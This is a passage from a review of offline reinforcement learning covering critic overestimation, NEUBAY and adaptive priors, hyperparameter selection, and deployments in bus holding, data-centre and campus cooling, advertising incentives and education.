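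Without a penalty, a critic's overestimates can ruin training, as happened with D4PG in Paine and colleagues' study. NEUBAY limits the damage by simulating for longer. If it simulates H steps before using the critic, the training target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ

With γ at 0.99, a critic that overestimates by 100 points adds 95 points of error to the target after 5 simulated steps, 53 after 64 and less than 1 after 512. But with more steps, the target depends more on the simulators, whose errors can build up. NEUBAY therefore ends a simulated episode when its 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. It also normalises the values inside each network, which keeps predicted states from growing out of control.

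The long simulations were essential. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the simulations lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers ended simulations at a lower level of disagreement, the 90th percentile in the log, the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5 and the critics' estimates became far too high.

NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three. Its overall averages were lower than those of the best conservative methods.

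| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (best that learns a model) |
| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (best that learns a model) |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality logs with narrow coverage, the kind that factories and hospitals tend to have. On the medium Hopper log, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty differed from task to task, and on AntMaze every penalty made the results worse. Even with a method that drops conservatism, then, the operator still has to decide how much of it a task needs.

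Ni and colleagues also trained versions of NEUBAY without memory, which shows how much adaptation contributed. Removing memory lowered the average score from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. NEUBAY needed memory in the mazes, but most of its performance on the walking and running robots came from other parts of the method.

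### Choosing a policy for how well it improves

Several of the same researchers made a broader argument in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, September 2026). They argue that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce an *adaptive prior*, a starting policy that is good at improving. Such a policy needs a memory, a tendency to explore uncertain actions, and the ability to correct its mistakes. It might improve by using its memory, planning ahead, or updating its weights temporarily or permanently.

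Conservative training may remove options that later learning cannot easily recover. If a policy almost never takes an action, it will collect almost no evidence that the action is good. At a probability of one in 10,000 per step, a robot that takes 1,000 steps per episode would try the action about once in ten episodes, and a single try might not be enough to learn from.

The position paper therefore proposes scoring a policy by its total return over K episodes, averaged over a range of environments, with the policy keeping its memory between episodes. Suppose policy A earns 60 in every episode, and policy B earns 40, 55, 70, 75 and 75 in its first five. A leads by 180 to 165 after three episodes, but B leads by 315 to 300 after five. To choose between them, the operator has to know how long the policy will be in use and how much early loss is acceptable.

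One opposing view is that conservatism should come first because estimates for unfamiliar actions are unreliable and mistakes can be dangerous. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary and mention LION, which lets users adjust how conservative the policy is, as one way to provide it. Another view is that offline training should only provide a stable starting point and leave adaptation to online learning. Ni and colleagues consider this reasonable where live interaction is plentiful, but not where it is scarce or expensive.

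The paper presents an argument and a research agenda, but no new experiments. It acknowledges that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves through interaction, and that there is little theory about which logs favour adaptive policies. Its evidence comes mainly from earlier work, including the experiments with APE-V and NEUBAY, in which adaptation helped a lot on some tasks and not at all on others.

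### Feedback and early mistakes

A policy needs timely feedback to adapt. An agent that tries a locked door can learn in one step that it is locked. In sepsis treatment, the reward may be survival at the end of the stay, so a policy would have to learn from changes in vital signs during treatment, and those changes may have causes other than the last dose. LION and AutoLION need even more feedback because they compare returns from whole episodes. If each episode were a week of plant operation, testing the 21 levels that LION tried on one log would take almost five months, even with only one episode per level.

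The feedback also has to distinguish between the possibilities. If a high dose and a low dose have the same visible effects for two days, and one of them damages the kidneys on the third, a policy with memory can't learn which one is harmful until the damage has begun. Similarly, reweighting an ensemble can't correct a wrong prediction that all its members make.

Early mistakes must also be tolerable. In the two-door example, if trying the wrong door ends the episode, the adaptive policy gets out half the time, like the fixed one, because it never gets a second attempt. A policy that optimises its average return may still take such a risk if the possible gain is large enough. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty for uncertainty where safety is critical, but the penalty's strength is another hyperparameter that the operator can't test live.

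LION handles this problem better than a policy that explores by itself, because it starts from familiar behaviour and a person decides when to move away from it. This protection works only if the system gets worse gradually. A small increase in λ may have no visible effect for weeks and then take a machine past a limit it had never reached.

### The hyperparameters that remain

Each of these methods replaces one difficult choice with others, and the researchers made these in quite different ways.

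| Method | Settings that remain | How the researchers set them |
|---|---|---|
| LION | Design of the learned models | By prediction error on held-out transitions |
| LION | Distribution of λ; weight on logged actions at λ = 0 | Copied the first from earlier work and fixed the second at 0.1 without experiments |
| AutoLION | Search strategy | Compared seven by their live returns |
| APE-V | Number of critics; distribution of their weights in training; pessimism of each critic | Used different values for each group of tasks, with those for pessimism on D4RL taken from SAC-N |
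| NEUBAY | Learning rate of the policy's memory; share of real data in training | Tuned both for each dataset by live returns |

LION comes closest to a fully offline procedure. An operator can check the two fixed settings without live trials by testing whether the policy still copies the logged actions at λ = 0. When LION was tested this way, the weight on logged actions made little difference as long as it was above zero. The method deliberately leaves only λ to be set during live use.

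In APE-V's D4RL experiments, the number of critics set the highest level of pessimism. It was 10 for HalfCheetah, 20 for Walker2d and 500 for Hopper, all taken from SAC-N's published code. Someone using APE-V on a new robot would not know whether to choose a number closer to 10 or to 500.

NEUBAY's results depend most directly on live tuning. Ni and colleagues chose its two settings by testing the final policies in the true environment, and they reported the best result for each dataset. The competing methods were tuned the same way, so the scores show what each algorithm can achieve after live tuning. NEUBAY's best settings differed between datasets, so using a single default would probably lower its scores.

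Ni and colleagues leave offline selection to future work and suggest testing the candidates in the learned simulators, as Fellows and colleagues do. Unlike FQE, a learned simulator can run an adaptive policy with its memory intact. But NEUBAY's policies learn in those same simulators, so an operator would need a second, separately trained set of simulators to tell whether a high score comes from adapting well or from exploiting errors in the first set.

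## Bus holding and the record of systems in use

Most tests of offline selection use simulated robots and games. *From Observation to Intervention* applies Paine and colleagues' selection workflow to the buses on route 34 in Chengdu, China. Other teams have used policies trained on logs to control real cooling systems, lessons and advertisements, though some published little about how they chose the hyperparameters.

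### Learning to hold buses from a log without holds

Route 34 is a loop with 43 stops. Buses set off at even intervals, but a late bus finds more passengers waiting at each stop and falls further behind, while the bus behind it finds fewer and catches up. Holding a bus briefly at a stop can prevent this bunching. Each time a bus is ready to leave, the policy receives the stop's number and the distances to the buses ahead and behind. It chooses a hold between zero and a maximum set by the transit agency. The reward is higher when buses are evenly spaced and slightly lower when the hold is long.

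Training the algorithm on buses in service would make the service worse at first. In simulation, an online version initially produced more irregular intervals between buses than no control did. Poor regularity and long holds lasted for about 40 morning peaks, which would take about 40 days in real service.

GPS records of ordinary service avoid this cost, but they contain no holds, so they show only what happens when every bus leaves immediately. The researchers therefore relabel random delays as holds. If trips to the next stop take μ seconds on average, with a standard deviation of σ, a trip of y seconds gets the label

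hold = W/(ησ) × max(0, y − μ), up to a limit of W

where W is the longest hold allowed and η is a hyperparameter. Suppose W is 60 seconds, μ is 120 and σ is 30. With η at 2, a trip of 135 seconds gets a hold of 15 seconds, equal to the delay. With η at 1, it gets a hold of 30 seconds, so the policy would learn that holds have half their real effect.

The label matches the delay when η equals W/σ. An operator can calculate this ratio from the log, but σ differs between stretches of road, so no single η suits them all. The researchers instead chose η from four values by comparing their returns in a simulator. They took the other settings from a search over 576 combinations for the online version, also scored in the simulator. This tuning, which requires a simulator, produced an offline policy that performed about as well as the online one and needed about 25% less holding time than a standard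 rule to reach the same regularity.

### Ranking the bus policies by their critics

A separate experiment tested selection without using the simulator. The researchers trained policies under about 55 settings, judging by the reported p-value, on the same 50 morning peaks of uncontrolled service. They scored each policy by its critic's average value in the last of 20 passes through the data. To check the scores, they ran every policy for 100 episodes and measured its "actual" return.

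"Actual" here means simulated. The researchers fitted the simulator's travel times and passenger arrivals to GPS records from the route, and took the passengers' destinations from another study. The 50 training mornings came from the same simulator, so the log matched the test conditions more closely than records from a real route would match its future traffic. The researchers are trying to arrange a street test with the local transit agency.

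The Spearman correlation between critic value and return was 0.67, but this may show only that critic values distinguished failed policies from the rest. The policies formed two clusters, one with very low returns and one with returns mostly between −0.25 and −0.18. If a third of the policies were in the low-return cluster, a score that separated the clusters perfectly but ordered the policies within each at random would have an expected correlation of 0.67 with return. The paper does not give the size of each cluster.

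Avoiding the failures was enough to produce a good shortlist. The table lists the five policies with the highest critic values, in order, and the best policy in the sweep.

| Policy | Variation in intervals between buses (seconds) | Average hold (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 125 | 15 |
| Second | 111 | 18 |
| Third | 117 | 17 |
| Fourth | 98 | 28 |
| Fifth | 113 | 44 |
| Best in the sweep | 96 | 28 |

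The fourth policy nearly matched the best one. For the same amount of holding, the first four all gave more regular service than the online version. The fifth held buses longer than the fourth and gave less regular service.

An operator who could deploy only one policy would have chosen the first. It held buses for about half as long as the fourth, which was the best policy, but left the intervals 29 seconds more variable. Only a live trial could show that the fourth was better. The researchers suggest running the shortlisted policies on different days and keeping the best, but traffic on a single morning could determine which policy looks best. They averaged their own measurements over 100 mornings per policy.

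### Why the training critic could work here

In Paine and colleagues' study, training critics overestimated returns, most of all for D4PG, the algorithm without conservatism. The bus algorithm has no conservatism either, yet all its critics underestimated returns. The bus researchers suggest that uncontrolled service mostly produces low rewards, which makes the critics pessimistic. This may explain why the estimates were low, but not why they ranked the policies fairly well, since pessimism that varied between policies could have put them in the wrong order.

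The log's coverage of possible actions is a more likely reason. The action is a single number, and the relabelled delays do not depend on the spacing between buses, so the log contains both short and long holds in similar situations. This leaves few untested actions whose values the critic might overestimate.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained policies on 50 mornings in which a fixed rule set each hold based on the gap to the bus ahead, so similar gaps always came with similar holds. These policies did worse than both the rule itself and the policies trained on uncontrolled service.

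The low discount factor of 0.9 probably helped too. If every training target is 0.01 too high, the error in the critic's value can build up to 0.1, compared with 1 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The researchers did not compare the critic value with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) or any other score, so another score may have given a better ranking. The result also does not carry over easily to a system with many controls and a log from one consistent operator.

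### An offline policy in a working data centre

The most extensive recent deployment controlled such a system. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that controlled cooling in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China for over 2,000 hours in 2024. Every five minutes, it set the fan speed and water valve of up to 11 cooling units. It had learned from 15 to 20 months of records for each room. Conventional controllers had made the decisions in those records, and they often left fan speeds almost constant.

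The algorithm extends TD3+BC with a learned model of how heat moves through the room. The researchers fixed every hyperparameter except α, which they tuned between 2.5 (the usual TD3+BC default) and 10 (less cautious). They selected models through "a series of offline policy evaluation tests and open-loop inspections". An open-loop inspection usually means giving a policy recorded sensor readings and checking its proposed actions without carrying them out.

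The paper does not report the evaluation method, the number of candidates or their scores. It reports that a moderately higher α saved more energy, but not whether this finding came from estimates or live runs. If live runs guided the choice, the selection was not fully offline.

Staged deployment limited the possible harm. The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room while conventional controllers ran the rest, then six, then all of them. The system also smoothed the policy's commands by averaging each one with the previous four. In a comparison of several algorithms on a separate testbed with 22 servers, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed for caution, used little energy but failed a safety check because it let the air become too warm.

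In the server rooms, the ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%, and temperatures stayed within the limit. The largest savings come from comparing autumn results with two days of conventional control in May, so the season may have affected them. But the ratio also fell clearly when the policy took over during two autumn periods of stable server load, so the evidence that the policy saved energy is stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

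Zhan and colleagues published no predicted savings to compare with the measured ones. Another data centre could copy their range for α, but its engineers would not know whether the offline tests had picked an unusually good policy or whether any value in the range would have worked. They also would not know how many candidates failed the inspections, or why.

### Testing a model against engineers' knowledge

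*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) documents the selection step of an earlier cooling project more fully. In that project, DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane controlled the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use building. Their system began with logged data but retrained every day on new data, including data from its own experiments, so it was offline only at the start.

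The team had no simulator and found that prediction error was a misleading way to choose models. The old controller followed fixed rules, and many of its actions hardly changed in the log. A model could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand without using the actions. Such a model is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use whatever the policy does.

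The engineers therefore wrote tests of cause and effect. They knew, for example, that running two chillers at low demand uses more energy than running one. To test a model on this, they took a record with low demand and two chillers, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the change in the model's prediction with the expected change. They collected a few dozen such relationships and averaged the errors into one score, which became "the main deciding factor on whether to deploy a new model". They accepted higher prediction error to get a better score.

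Some relationships remained hard to learn from the old controller's records. The team eventually trained only on data collected while its own system varied its actions, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. On the bus route, random traffic supplied this variation without experiments.

To measure savings, the team alternated daily between the new system and Trane's controller for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar temperatures and demand. The new system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Changing weather made it impractical to test different models side by side, so there is no evidence of how closely the test scores tracked real savings.

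*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. More generally, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployed cooling systems, and that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

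### Predictions compared with live results

Online services can compare predictions with outcomes more easily, because they can assign users to different policies at random. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for policies that set rewards for people who view advertisements. Live tests compared pairs of policies, and the researchers then scored the same pairs with FQE and with another score built from predictions for individual ad requests. Both scores broadly agreed with the live tests about which policy in each pair did better on each measure. The researchers do not claim that either score predicts the size of the difference without bias. The comparison covers four deployed policies, which form at most six pairs, so even complete agreement would be limited evidence.

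In education, *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports offline evaluation followed by live tests over 166,000 practice sessions. The share of successful biology sessions rose from 67.6% with random assistance to 71.2% with the learned policy. Offline evaluation was much easier here than for a long treatment, because each decision stands alone and random assistance gives the log good coverage. The offline and live results are not directly comparable, because the offline estimates measured the effect of each piece of help and the live results measured whole sessions.

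A university probability course with 1,288 students over six semesters provided a closer test of selection. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) used records from the first five semesters to decide which of three trained policies and a benchmark to use in the sixth. For each of 12 problems, a policy decided whether the student should work alone, get hints or see the solution. The return was the student's improvement between two exams.

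Like the bus critics, standard estimators, including FQE and weighted importance sampling, were better at avoiding a poor policy than at finding the best one. They mostly chose policies that beat the benchmark but were not the best available.

Gao and colleagues' method sorts students into four groups by their initial data and selects a policy for each group. Its estimates were closer to the measured results than those of the standard methods. In the two largest groups, with 122 of the 140 students in the sixth semester, it did about as well as the best standard method for each student. Its advantage came from the other two groups, which had only 12 and 6 students. In the group of 6, the average learning gain was 31.7 with the new method's choice and −19.9 with the standard choice, but the 95% interval for the standard choice's average ran from −72.1 to 32.4.
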